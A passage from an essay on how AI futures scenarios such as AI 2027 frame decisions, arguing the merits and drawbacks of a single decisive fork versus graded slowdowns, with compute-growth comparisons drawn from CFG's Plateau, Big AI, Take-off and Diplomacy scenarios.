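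A single fork also suits a very fast intelligence explosion, which leaves little time for repeated decisions. At the pace *AI 2027* describes for September 2027, a committee that met monthly would miss about four years' worth of algorithmic progress between meetings. In the invented example, cutting the number of quarters from eight to two lowers the chance of a slowdown from 57% to 19%. A gradual story would then be the misleading one, because it would include corrections that nobody would have time to make.

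Even if an intelligence explosion leaves time for only one decision in its last months, in the years before it companies still decide how to secure their models and governments decide whether to build inspection equipment. A very fast explosion makes the final choice more important, and it also makes this earlier preparation more important because nobody could start preparing afterwards.

### The case against one fork

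A fork hides preconditions because readers look at what differs between the endings. They see that six people voted for caution and may not notice that someone had to collect the evidence, protect the person who leaked it and keep the rival from catching up. Those parts of the story are in both endings, so they seem like background. A scenario can mention every one of them, as *AI 2027* mostly does, without changing what readers remember.

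A single fork also makes slowing down look like an all-or-nothing choice, whereas pace varies by degree in CFG's background figures. The computing power behind the largest training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in Plateau, 3-fold in Big AI and 3.5-fold in Take-off. Three years at those starting rates would multiply it by about 16, 27 and 43. CFG also assumes that growth tails off fastest in Plateau, which would widen the gap. In Big AI, uncertainty about regulation slows training around 2027, which CFG calls "a drag rather than a halt". In Diplomacy, the growth of training slows markedly after the breach, but training continues.

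If a measure lowered the yearly growth of the largest training run from 3.5-fold to 3-fold, the largest run after five years would be less than half the size it would otherwise have been, since $(3/3.5)^5$ is about 0.46. To someone choosing only between a race and a slowdown, the measure would look like a failure, because the companies would still be racing. Its value depends on how much of AI's progress comes from computing power and how much from better algorithms, which a scenario with two endings doesn't show.

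Defenders of the fork could reply that degrees of slowness don't matter if only a complete stop is safe. People who believe this have good reason to write about a stop, but they still need to explain how the world gets there. A smaller slowdown might be one of the steps, or it might become a substitute for stopping, like the compromise in the race ending of *AI 2027*.

The last problem is that a story with one decisive meeting suggests that the meeting will be easy to recognise and that little is at stake before it. Birkland's word "potential" is a useful caution here. Depending on what follows, a history written ten years from now could treat the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in 2026, the break-in, the employees' letter or Anthropic's delay as the turning point. Someone who was waiting to act until a vote like the one in *AI 2027* would have done nothing during any of these events.
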